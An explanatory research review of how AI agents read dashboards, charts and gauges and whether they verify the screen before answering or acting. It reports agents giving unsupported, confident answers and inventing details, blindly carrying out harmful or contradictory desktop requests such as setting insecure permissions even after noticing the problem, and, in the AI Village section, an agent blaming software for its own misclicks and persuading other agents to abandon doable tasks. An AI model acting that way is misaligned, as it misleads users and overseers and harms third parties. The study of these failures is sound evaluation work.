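Agents still get many questions about dashboards, charts and gauges wrong, even though they rarely miscopy a printed number. In the newest dashboard test, from September 2026, the best model answered just over half of the questions correctly. In two large tests of gauge reading, the best model in each scored 30% and 26%, though Google DeepMind's model for robots has scored much higher.

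### What a reading consists of

A dashboard reader has to interpret a value using its unit, scale, time range, filter, threshold and freshness. Suppose the example dashboard also has a chart of the last 30 days, and the company promises its customers 99.99% uptime.

| Part | On the dashboard | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 99.98 | A misread digit changes the answer |
| Unit | Percent of minutes | Percent of requests would measure something else |
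| Scale | Chart axis from 99.9% to 100% | A tiny dip looks like a collapse |
| Time range | Last 30 days | 99.98% means 9 minutes of downtime in 30 days, but 105 in a year |
| Filter | Region: Europe | An outage in Asia doesn't appear |
| Threshold | 99.99% | The green number is below the promised level |
| Freshness | Updated 3 days ago | The service may be down now |

Small error rates add up. If an agent got each part right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right in

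0.98⁷ ≈ 87%

of its readings.

*WidgetVA* (2026) notes that important evidence on real dashboards often stays hidden until someone filters the data, drills down or hovers over a chart. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), which presents a model for finding anomalies in plots, warns that zooming too far in or out of the time range may obscure them. If an agent assembles the dashboard itself, a filter may also not apply to every chart. *Agentic Dashboards* (Lee, Kuo and Ma, 2026) cautions that such a dashboard can look correct even when the analysis behind it is flawed.

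### DashboardQA

*DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2025) contains 405 questions about 112 interactive dashboards from Tableau Public, a site for publishing dashboards. Agents had up to 25 steps to find each answer. Most numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 5% of the correct value. That is a loose standard for monitoring, since an answer of 95% would pass when the correct value was 99.98%.

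| Agent | Screenshots only | Screenshots and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86% | 38.69% |
| GPT-4o | 11.50% | 22.94% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 22.69% | 18.50% |
| GPT-4o, with Jedi-7B choosing where to click | 33.09% | – |

The best score was 38.69%. Trouble locating targets probably explains much of the difficulty. With the same screenshots, GPT-4o's score nearly tripled when Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find interface elements, located its targets. The accessibility tree lists where elements are, which may partly explain why it helped Gemini.

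Kartha and colleagues name three main weaknesses: locating elements, planning the navigation and reasoning about the data. They don't report how often each one caused a failure, but they do report that Gemini reached the 25-step limit in 77 cases. Their error analysis covers 20 difficult runs by the two best agents. In some, an agent lost track of which menu items it had already selected and went through them again. In others, an agent recalled the wrong year from an earlier step or drew the wrong conclusion from a chart with several lines. Some screenshots were also taken before the dashboard had finished updating, so the agent kept an outdated value.

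Only 21 of the 294 items whose views the team tabulated could be answered from a single view, so an agent that read the opening screen perfectly would still lack the information for most of them.

### Newer models

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DashAct*, tested nine models on 348 questions about 142 real dashboards, using only screenshots. They recorded each agent's answers and whether it completed the key steps, such as opening a menu or selecting a bar. In a separate test, they described either a control, such as a menu or button, or a chart mark, such as a bar or point, and asked the model to point to it.

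| Model | Key steps completed | Correct answers | Controls found | Chart marks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% | 51.7% | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.1% | 47.7% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| OpAgent-32B | 37.8% | 33.0% | 88.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 17.8% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 2.3% |

Every model found controls more easily than chart marks, and an overall gap remained after the team adjusted for size. This matters because many dashboards show an exact value only when the pointer is over the right mark. GPT-5's low score is weak evidence of how well it reads. When it had to choose the next action, it pointed to the correct chart or panel 61.8% of the time but hit the target inside it only 8.1% of the time.

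Gemini 3 Flash's 51.7% is far above the 11.86% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on DashboardQA with screenshots alone. Some of that difference may come from the questions, which took an average of 3.99 key steps in the version of DashboardQA that Zhang and colleagues adapted and 2.15 in DashAct. But the DashAct dashboards had more charts and tables. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may do better.

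Agents often reached the right view but still answered wrongly. Some completed every key step and still failed, particularly when they had to combine values from different views. The team also trained a system based on Qwen3-VL-8B to plan and click better, and compared it with the original model on 35 tasks. The trained system completed 44 of 86 key steps, up from 12, but gave only three correct answers, up from two.

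In one run, OpAgent-32B kept searching the visible dashboard for a filter that was inside a closed panel. It could find the button that opened the panel when the researchers described the button, and it chose the right filter when they showed it the open panel. Its mistake was not realising that it had to open something to see the filter.

### Charts that mislead

A chart can plot accurate data and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 800 pairs of charts. Each pair used the same data, but one chart had a misleading design. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and the team checked whether the misleading design shifted their answers.

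Turning the vertical axis upside down, so that higher values sit lower, shifted the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing the chart affected nine. Starting the axis above zero, which makes small differences look large, affected seven, including all five commercial models.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measured how much error each design added. Their Deception Score is the average of

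|M − G| − |O − G|,

where G is the correct point on the scale, O is the model's answer for the ordinary chart and M is its answer for the misleading one. If the correct answer is 3 and the model answers 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one, the design has added 3 − 1 = 2 points of error.

| Model | Upside-down axis | Cut axis | All eight designs | All eight, after describing the chart first |
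|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The upside-down axis was by far the most harmful design. It added about two points or more for eight of the ten models and accounted for about half of GPT-4o's total. An agent that misreads such an axis on a monitoring chart could report a rising error rate as a falling one.

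The evidence on cut axes is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers shifted clearly in the first study, in 2025, but the follow-up found no significant shift and no added error. Stretching and squashing affected nine models in the first study and only one in the follow-up. The follow-up used some different models and more varied charts, and either could explain the different results. Cut axes are hard to avoid in monitoring, because a change from 99.99% to 99.95% would be invisible on an axis that starts at zero.

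In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4% accuracy, about the same as random guessing, and warnings helped little. Misleading charts also lowered human accuracy, from 80% to 39% on one of the test's three sets of charts and from 89% to 49% on another.

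The team then gave three small open models a warning that described the chart's specific flaw. Accuracy rose by at most 4.9 percentage points, or about seven questions, which could be chance. This is a best case, because an agent at work would first have to find the flaw itself.

Replacing the chart with a table of its data worked better. Accuracy rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points when a model extracted the table and a text-only model answered from it alone. On ordinary charts, however, accuracy fell by up to 8.5 points for two of the three models, because the extraction sometimes lost or changed values. Supplying both the table and the chart brought no significant gain, apparently because the models kept relying on the image.

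The 2026 follow-up had more success with a similar combination. One model call described the chart's data, axes and scales, and another answered using both the description and the image. Added error fell for eight of the ten models, perhaps because they were newer or because the description covered more than the data. It rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one small Qwen model. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted in its description that the axis was upside down but answered as if it weren't.

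### Gauges

Reading pressure gauges, thermometers and meters requires a different skill, because the reader often has to work out a value from a pointer's position. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the research institute BAAI, introduced MeasureBench, which has 1,272 photographs of real instruments and 1,170 artificial images. An answer counts as correct if the unit is right and the value falls within an accepted range.

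Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 30.2% on the photographs. It got the unit right 96.2% of the time but the value only 30.7% of the time. It read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, compared with 31.5% of dials and 21.9% of straight scales such as rulers. On instruments that combine several displays, it scored 3.8%. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

Some of the errors seem to come from models defaulting to a familiar answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clock photographs. Advertisements usually show clocks at that time, so the model may have learned it as the typical answer.

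Images from industrial sites are harder still to read. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks using images from real industrial monitoring. Taking each model's best result from five runs, the top model got both the value and the unit right in 25.7% of cases. On oil-level gauges, where the reader has to find the surface of the liquid, many models answered with stray text from the scene, such as "STOP". Models also gave confident readings when dirt or an obstruction hid the evidence.

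The annotators linked 20.7% of the wrong values to an awkward camera angle, 18.3% to partial obstruction and 37.1% to a mixture of causes. These shares don't show how much each condition reduces accuracy, because that also depends on how often the condition appears in images that models read correctly.

More specialised models can do much better. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced instrument reading in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robots. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the model read 86% of instruments correctly, or 93% when it could zoom in and run code, while the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash read 67%. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 gives robots a sharper brain* explains that the model marks points on the gauge and uses code to calculate the proportions between them. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation now lists a successor,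 ER 2, which also reads instruments.

These scores show that models can do better than the low results elsewhere. But the gauges in DeepMind's test may have been easier than those in MeasureBench, so we can't tell from the scores how much models have improved since then.

### Gauges that move

*Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash could report an instrument's reading as it changed. The 54 videos showed three instruments that a laboratory machine moved at set speeds, and included an on-screen clock. The instruments had a dial, a straight scale and a Vernier scale, which people read by lining up two sets of marks. A model passed if its average error was within 5% of the measurement range and its readings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones.

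Only GPT-5.4 passed, and only in two settings with the straight-scale gauge. All four models read the digital clock almost perfectly, so reading the time was not the problem. Some models reported the same value while the pointer moved, and others repeated one value for a while and then jumped to another. Reporting a constant value is a particularly bad error in monitoring because it makes the equipment look stable.

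Fu and colleagues suspect that the models process a video as a few disconnected snapshots. The failures probably weren't due to chance, at least for Gemini 3 Flash, which failed all ten runs when the team repeated one setting. An agent that checks a gauge every five minutes needs only one accurate reading each time, so this test matters most for equipment whose readings change within seconds.

### Errors per day

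An agent that checks a dashboard every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If it gets a share e of them wrong, the expected number of errors per day is

288 × e.

No published error rate fits a monitoring agent exactly, so the table uses one assumed rate and three from very different tests.

| Error rate per check | Where the rate comes from | Expected errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | Misread values in the audit of a phone shopping app | 0.2 |
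| 1% | Assumption | 2.9 |
| 7% | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on gauges, with zooming and code | 20 |
| 48.3% | Gemini 3 Flash on DashAct | 139 |

The last figure is probably much too high for an agent that rereads one simple screen, because DashAct questions require navigation. The first figure is probably too low, because it includes only misread values, not missed filters and dates.

The average also hides how errors cluster. At 1%, independent errors would spoil at least one check on

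1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

of days. But the dashboard may look almost the same all day. If the agent either misunderstands its layout or doesn't, 99 days in 100 could be free of errors, and on the remaining day all 288 checks could be wrong. The average is 2.9 errors per day in both cases.

Clustered misses matter most when something breaks. Suppose a fault lasts 30 minutes, long enough for six checks, and the agent has a 10% chance of missing it each time. The chance of missing it all six times is one in a million if the misses are independent, but one in ten if they all have the same cause, such as a filter that hides the failing region. The agent will also miss any fault that begins and ends between two checks, however well it reads the screen.

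False alarms also mount up. Suppose a fault like this happens once a month and the agent raises a false alarm in 1% of its other checks. Staff would get

(30 × 288 − 6) × 0.01 ≈ 86

false alarms for each real fault, and might stop paying attention to them.

### When a second reader misses the same thing

Adding a second agent seems an obvious safeguard, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the "Updated 3 days ago" caption stays on the dashboard all day, each agent overlooks it in a share p of checks, and either can raise the alarm. Both overlook it in a share

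p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

of checks, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the agents always miss the caption together. The table assumes that p is 5%, so one agent alone would overlook the caption 14.4 times a day.

| Correlation between misses | Both overlook the caption | Times per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.6 |
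| 0.9 | 4.5% | 13.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 14.4 |

If the two agents' misses are independent, the second agent catches 95% of what the first overlooks, but it catches less than half if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second agent also adds false alarms. If each agent independently raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, the expected number of checks with a false alarm rises from 2.9 to 5.7 a day.

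Several results suggest that agents share many errors. All 19 agents in the simulated phone apps failed the same 159 tasks. The upside-down axis misled GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 by similar amounts, although they come from different companies. Haiku may therefore be a poor check on GPT-4o, though similar averages don't prove that the two models fail on the same charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a better check for this weakness.

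Two different models can still fail in the same way if they get the same input. For example, neither can report a filter if neither receives a screenshot of the open filter panel. The same narrow request may also lead both to omit the same caption.

### Monitoring in practice

These estimates come from tests and stated assumptions, not from records of failures at working sites. Labellerr says that Boston Dynamics has deployed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to read physical gauges, as part of the inspection software for Spot, its four-legged robot. The published 86% and 93% are test scores, so they don't show how often Spot misreads a gauge during inspections or what happens when it does.

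Software monitoring often doesn't need an agent to read the screen. *The SVOM French Science Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes a space mission's computer systems, which administrators monitor with Grafana, a common dashboard program. Grafana's alert rules regularly check the underlying measurements and notify staff when one crosses a threshold. These alerts are the centre's main warning of problems such as full disks, overloaded processors and missing data. Because the rules use the measurements directly, they avoid chart-reading errors, though a rule can still have the wrong threshold or check the wrong measurement.

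Some AI systems for IT monitoring also work from the data instead of screenshots. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an agent that takes a question in plain language and writes the specification for a chart that answers it. This approach can still lose information, because the agent first removes any column with more than half of its values missing. In monitoring data, those gaps could be evidence that a sensor or server has stopped reporting.

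## Do agents check the screen before they answer or act?

Agents often answer or act without checking what is on the screen. On English web tasks, Gemini 3 Flash gave a successful-looking answer 87% of the time, but the pages it had viewed fully supported that answer in only 56% of tasks. When an instruction contradicted the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped in 11.5% of cases. Telling agents to check first usually helps, but it leaves many errors and can prevent some good answers.

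### Answers that look successful

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to justify its answer. In one task, a user with a tiny apartment wants furniture from IKEA's site for a cousin who sometimes stays overnight. The agent can recommend any suitable item, but its screenshots have to show that the item works as a bed without taking up too much of the room.

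A judging model then decides three things about each run: whether the answer looks like a useful response (s), whether the screenshots contain the required facts (e), and whether they support the answer's main claims (g). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three rates are the averages over all tasks of

s, s × e and s × e × g.

Each rate counts only runs included in the previous one. In English, Gemini's rates were 87.14% (61 of 70 tasks), 70.00% (49) and 55.71% (39).

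The drop from 61 to 49 comes from twelve runs in which the answer looked successful although the agent never had all the required facts on screen. In one, a user with a finance background wanted a data analytics certificate for beginners on Coursera. The agent waited twice on the home page, opened nothing, and then recommended Google's certificate with a detailed account of its curriculum. The recommendation may well be good, but the home page showed only the certificate's title and provider, so the agent hadn't checked whether it suited beginners.

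The drop from 49 to 39 reflects claims that went beyond the evidence. In one such run, an agent viewed photographs of a recreation area and reported a child playing in the sand, a detail that human annotators did not accept. The judge's instructions rule out even plausible inferences, such as concluding from a recipe's title that the dish is easy to cook. Some of these ten answers may therefore contain sensible conclusions.

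None of the three rates separately measures how often agents leave out information they have seen. An agent that views the dashboard's caption but answers only "Uptime is 99.98%" could pass all three tests, unless the judge decided that an answer without the date was not useful to the user.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini compared

The table shows the English results. Its last column, calculated from the other columns, gives the share of successful-looking answers that also passed both evidence tests.

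| Model | Looked successful | Also viewed the required facts | Also supported its claims | Share fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.14% | 70.00% | 55.71% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.00% | 57.14% | 35.71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.00% | 61.43% | 51.43% | 73% |

Claude did better than GPT-5.4 when only the answers were judged, by 56 tasks to 49, but GPT-5.4 gave more supported answers, 36 to Claude's 25. On the Korean tasks, Claude gave supported answers more often than GPT-5.4, at 30.00% compared with 27.33%, and Gemini again led with 45.33%. All three models ran in the same browser program, so the results may not match those of the companies' own products, and each company has since released newer models.

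How often Gemini's answers were supported also depended on the type of task. It gave supported answers to 81.48% of the English tasks that mainly required matching the user's words to the site's labels. On tasks that depended on pictures, badges or layout, 81.82% of its answers looked successful, but only 36.36% were fully supported.

Nam and colleagues argue that longer browsing does not by itself explain supported answers, since those runs were not consistently longer than other successful-looking ones. For Claude on the Korean tasks, though, short runs seem to explain a lot. It gave 111 successful-looking answers after 12.75 steps on average, and the 63 with the required evidence took 18.02 steps. The other 48 must therefore have taken about

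(111 × 12.75 − 63 × 18.02) / 48 ≈ 5.8 steps.

By the same calculation, Gemini took about 28 steps per answer in the 16 cases where it answered without the required evidence, and GPT-5.4 took about 24 in its 19 cases. Claude seems to have stopped looking too soon, like the phone agents that read only part of a list. Gemini and GPT-5.4 searched for a long time and then answered without finding all the evidence. In English, Claude's step counts were much closer, at about 11 without the evidence and 15 with it.

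### Telling Gemini not to answer from memory

The team also told Gemini not to rely on its internal knowledge and, in another version, added examples of careful browsing. All three rates fell, and the team concludes that prompting alone can't fix the problem. The results look more favourable when the rates are converted into counts for both languages.

| Prompt | Supported answers | Successful-looking answers without full support |
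|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 107 | 76 |
| No internal knowledge | 96 | 43 |
| No internal knowledge, with examples | 82 | 38 |

The plain instruction removed 33 unsupported answers but also 11 supported ones. That could be worthwhile for someone monitoring a service, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a confident answer from memory. However, some of the 33 may have been correct, since the test measures whether the agent verified its answer, not whether it was true. Adding the examples seems less worthwhile, because it removed 14 more supported answers and only five more unsupported ones.

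### How a judge should read the screenshots

People can't check every run by hand, so the judging model needs to be reliable. The judge in *EVIDENT* first transcribes the visible text in each screenshot and describes important icons, images and selected states. It then matches the required facts and the agent's claims to this record, and finally decides whether the record supports them. During transcription, it is not allowed to compare the screen with the answer or treat the agent's thoughts as evidence.

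Nam and colleagues tested this approach against human verdicts on 126 runs. With the extracted text, Qwen3-VL-235B agreed with people in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the run. Agreement was only 64% to 72% when the model received all the screenshots at once, shrunk to fit, and 58% to 63% when it received them in batches of eight.

An automatic checker should therefore probably write down what each screenshot contains before it considers the answer. Asking it to transcribe everything is also close to the open instruction under which models in Shin's experiments reported nearly every danger. But it's unclear from the comparison which part of the method helped, because the alternatives also differed in image size or in how many screenshots the judge saw together.

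Extraction can also lose evidence permanently. In one run, an agent correctly described a table's round top and slim legs from a product photograph. The extracted text left out those details, and all three judging models the team tried failed to recognise that the answer was supported. Agreement with people was lowest on visual tasks, at 86% for the main judge, compared with 95% on tasks about labels. On the dashboard, such a checker would probably transcribe the caption but might not record that a button was grey. Keeping the original screenshots makes sense because a person or model can return to them when the text is inconclusive.

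Judges can also be too strict. One agent used the site's search box and correctly reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warnings, but two of the three judges marked the attempt as a failure because the agent had not opened the city's alerts page.

The main judge seems reliable when it reports that an agent did not view required information. Three people reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which the judge had found required evidence missing, and all three agreed in 25. They did not do the same review for runs the judge had passed, so this check gives no estimate of how many runs with missing evidence it failed to catch.

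### Carrying out a request that should raise doubts

Agents can do more damage by acting without checking than by answering without checking. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind goal-directedness" for pursuing a request regardless of its feasibility, safety or context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behaviour. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 showed the behaviour in 80.8% of tasks on average, ranging from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

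The team then tried two additions to the prompt. One told agents to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and context, and the other also told them to pause and reflect before each step. The table gives the average rate for each pattern.

| Pattern | Example | Ordinary prompt | Consider context | Also pause and reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting the contents of a file that turns out to hold a violent threat | 81.1% | 63.3% | 60.3% |
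| Guessing when a request is ambiguous | Running "the script" when the folder holds two, without reading either | 74.0% | 64.4% | 58.9% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" private files by giving everyone access to them | 87.4% | 68.1% | 65.2% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

The effect of asking agents to reflect varied widely between models. It cut Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1%, while the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 84.4% to 88.8%. These rates count tasks in which agents set out to take the undesired action, though they often failed to complete it. Agents fully carried it out in 41.3% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 27.3% with the instruction to reflect.

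The 80.8% figure is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary computer work, because Shayegani and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their judging model was also stricter than people about contradictory goals. When asked to crop an image to a negative size, some agents opened the image editor, identified the problem and stopped. The judging model still counted these runs as blind, but people usually did not.

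In some of the tasks, agents made mistakes that resemble selective reading. When GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user barely knew, it left the sharing menu on its default, "Full Access". That setting was qualifying information because it determined how much access the person would get. Another agent, asked to send colleagues an agenda, overlooked private notes in the document and sent the whole document.

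The researchers also reviewed the runs of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini by hand. In 186 of the 213 runs with blind behaviour (87%), the agent showed no sign of recognising the harm or contradiction. In the other 27, it recognised the problem but continued. One agent wrote that a file permission was insecure, named a safer one and then set the insecure one.

An agent can read a threat on the screen without recognising it as one. In the task with the threatening file, GPT-4.1 copied the threat word for word into its notes, recorded where the text box was on the screen, and planned how to select the text. It had read the screen accurately, but its reasoning covered only how to complete the next step. A sharper image wouldn't have helped, nor would it have made other agents untick the boxes they had noticed on manipulative websites.

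An agent should adjust its actions to what it finds, but that doesn't always mean stopping. If a file contains passwords, the agent can remove them and upload the rest. If a form asks for facts the user hasn't supplied, the agent can fill in the other fields.

### When the screen contradicts the instruction

In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5 almost never stopped when the screen contradicted its instruction. The test also includes instructions that contradict themselves, such as a request to click "Delete" to save a file. Comparing these two kinds of contradiction shows whether agents check the screen less carefully than the wording of the instruction. The first two results columns show how often the agent correctly stopped.

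| Model and prompt | Instruction contradicts itself | Instruction contradicts the screen | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary | 4.4% | 1.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5, told to check first | 50.6% | 48.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary | 31.5% | 11.5% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check first | 58.5% | 42.2% | 67.2% |

Claude caught contradictions in the wording nearly three times as often as contradictions with the screen. Instructing it to check narrowed this difference but did not remove it. GPT-5 rarely stopped for either kind without an instruction to check. With that instruction, it did about equally well on both.

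Only stopping counts as correct, so some sensible actions count as failures. In one example, the user asks for the red Aqua Mail icon, but the icon is blue. The user almost certainly still wants to open Aqua Mail. In another, the user asks for an item under $500, but the only item on the page costs $842.03, so selecting it would be a real mistake. The published results combine the two kinds of case, so they don't show how often agents made mistakes like the second.

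For open models, researchers can also change the internal calculation. Huang and colleagues recorded how a model's internal state differed between possible and contradictory requests, and found a direction v that pushes it towards stopping. At each affected layer, their method changes the state h to

h′ = h + m × α × v,

where α sets the strength of the push. The switch m is 1 if the state resembles those recorded for contradictory requests and 0 otherwise.

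With this change and the instruction to check, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped for 71.4% of the requests that the screen contradicted, compared with 36.6% with the instruction alone and 7.4% with neither. Its success on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. The switch is needed because pushing the 8-billion-parameter version towards stopping on every request cut its success on ordinary tasks from 70.8% to 46.2%.

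Contradictions that appear only partway through a task remain harder. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 2% of 50 such tasks by default, 12% with the instruction to check and 36% with both measures. An agent may check a request against the opening screen but not check again when a later page shows that the request can't be carried out.

### Blaming the software for a misclick

An agent also needs to look at the screen after it acts. The AI Village, a public experiment, shows what can happen when an agent misjudges the result. The AI models in it each have a computer and internet access, share a group chat, and pursue open-ended goals for weeks.

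Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in an online shop because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. It decided that the system had trapped it, and it published a plea for help.

Gemini's memory probably made things worse. It had recorded repeated interface errors there, and Tekofsky suggests these notes led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a bug. A mistaken belief about one screen could then affect how it interpreted later ones, even when those screens showed that the software was working.

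*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, who observed the project from outside, describes similar episodes. Gemini 2.5 Pro once led the other agents in a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 supposed bugs, but the project's director later explained that most of the trouble was user error. On another occasion, it tried to click a chat icon that did not exist, and the calculator opened. This became known as the "chat-to-calculator bug", although the calculator opening was good evidence that Gemini had clicked something other than a chat icon.

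Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Claude models sometimes gave up on tasks they could have done because Gemini had convinced them that the environment was broken. A second agent is a poor check on the first if it accepts the first agent's account instead of looking at the screen itself.

These cases show that the behaviour can happen, but not how common it is. The project ran one copy of each model with one continuous memory, so a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have behaved differently. Newer models have improved in some respects. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without signs of distress. It still reported bugs, though. When told that they were probably its own mistakes, it reasonably asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them, and the bugs did not reappear.

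### When the tools are at fault

Some failures come from the software between the model and the screen, which takes screenshots, carries out clicks and reports what happened. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* documents 335 such failures in 40 open-source agent programs. It traces 26.3% of them, or 88 cases, to faulty screen evidence. Working back from the published averages gives about 39 cases that tied a target to the wrong element or place, 35 that accepted something that didn't exist, and 14 that hid part of the interface's state.

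One program kept a transparent status window on top of the desktop. When its agent tried to send a WhatsApp message, the send button was visible in the screenshot and the model chose the right place to click, but the click landed on the status window and the message was never sent. In another program, taking a screenshot closed the drop-down menu that the agent had just opened, so the agent kept reopening it.

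Many cases involve both a model error and a tool fault, so giving a case a single label can mislead. The table lists the two separately for several cases in this section.

| Case | Model's part | Tool's part |
|---|---|---|
| Coursera recommendation | Answered without opening the course page | None reported |
| Gemini's shop listing | Clicked the wrong buttons and blamed the software | None reported |
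| WhatsApp message | None | Sent the click to the agent's own window |
| Menu that kept closing | Repeated a step that wasn't working | Closed the menu while taking the screenshot |
| Table column hidden to the right | Concluded that there was no match | Showed only the visible part, without indicating that the table scrolled sideways |
| Tap on item 70 of 66 | Chose an item that did not exist | Accepted the number without checking it |

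The researchers count the last case as an observation failure because the tool should have rejected the number. The 88 cases are therefore not a count of faulty screenshots.

The 335 failures include repeats of the same mistakes, because the team confirmed 99 defects from public bug reports, then searched the other programs for the same mistakes and counted each new reproduction as a separate failure. They were looking for tool defects, so the total can't show whether tools or models cause more errors overall. Tool faults are easy to miss, though, since 119 of the failures produced wrong behaviour without any signal that stopped the program.

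Developers can distinguish the model's errors from those of the tool that captures the screen and performs the clicks if they save the exact image sent to the model, a separate recording of the real screen, and both the requested and performed clicks. If a dashboard's caption appears in the recording but is missing from the same area of the saved image, the tool lost it. If the caption is legible in the saved image and the agent ignores it, the model is at fault.

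## Do closer views or a second source of information help?

Closer views and structured text both help agents, but they fix different errors. Zooming in makes small content easier to read and click. An accessibility tree or a page's code can supply information missing from the screenshot. Neither guarantees that an agent will use a caption it could already read. The table shows how both apply to the dashboard.

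| Why the agent missed "Updated 3 days ago" | Closer view | Accessibility tree or page code |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing made the caption illegible | Helps if the agent enlarges the right area | Helps if the text includes the caption |
| The caption was legible, but the agent ignored it | Helps only if something directs the agent to it | Offers a second chance, which the agent can also ignore |
| The caption was in a closed panel or below the screen's edge | No help | Helps if the text covers content that isn't on screen |

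### Zooming in step by step

*R-VLM* (Park, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to zoom in. The model first predicts a box around the target from the whole screenshot. A program then crops an area around that box, for example five times as wide and tall as the box, and enlarges it to the size of the original screenshot. The model predicts the target's position again in the enlarged view, and the program converts that position back to coordinates on the full screen.

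A second look at each screenshot raised the accuracy of SeeClick, an older open model, from 53.4% to 61.7% without retraining. This was on ScreenSpot, an early test of finding interface elements. The second look nearly doubled the time per screenshot, from 1.4 to 2.7 seconds. Four looks took 5.6 seconds and added only about one more percentage point than two.

The second look can find the target only if the first crop contains it. When the method failed, the first crop had contained the target in 75.6% of the cases involving text and 61.3% of those involving icons. In the other failures, the crop had cut the target out.

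*DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) zooms in repeatedly by cropping the image to a region half its size, centred on the model's guess, and has the model guess again. It stops when two successive guesses are closer together than a sixth of the image's diagonal, or after seven rounds. It runs this search once for text and once for icons, because models often click a word that matches the instruction when the target is an icon. The model then chooses between the two candidates on the full screenshot.

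Wu and colleagues' method, which zooms in over several rounds, raised OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 49.7%. Most of the gain came with the second round. The model scored 18.7% with a limit of one round, 40.2% with two, 46.7% with three and 48.9% with five. Wu and colleagues warn that excessive zooming removes useful context and lowers accuracy, but these scores level off without falling. The method can't go back if an early crop was wrong.

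These results come from weak models and measure clicks. GPT-6 Astra already scores above 90% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it has much less to gain.

### More detail without a second look

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Forward Beats Two*, ask whether the model needs a second look at the screenshot. They traced which parts of a screenshot Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, linked to the instruction at each layer. In the middle layers, the region with the strongest response contained the target up to 69.0% of the time on average. By the final layer, this had fallen to 14.0%. The model had often located the right area in its middle layers but no longer responded most strongly to it by the final layer, before writing the coordinates.

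To test whether that area affects the click, the team added 5.5 to the attention score of every visual token in the chosen region and subtracted 5.5 from all the others. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Doing the same for an equal number of random tokens helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 1.1 points. The two tests differed only in which tokens they favoured, so this is good evidence that attention to the right region helps.

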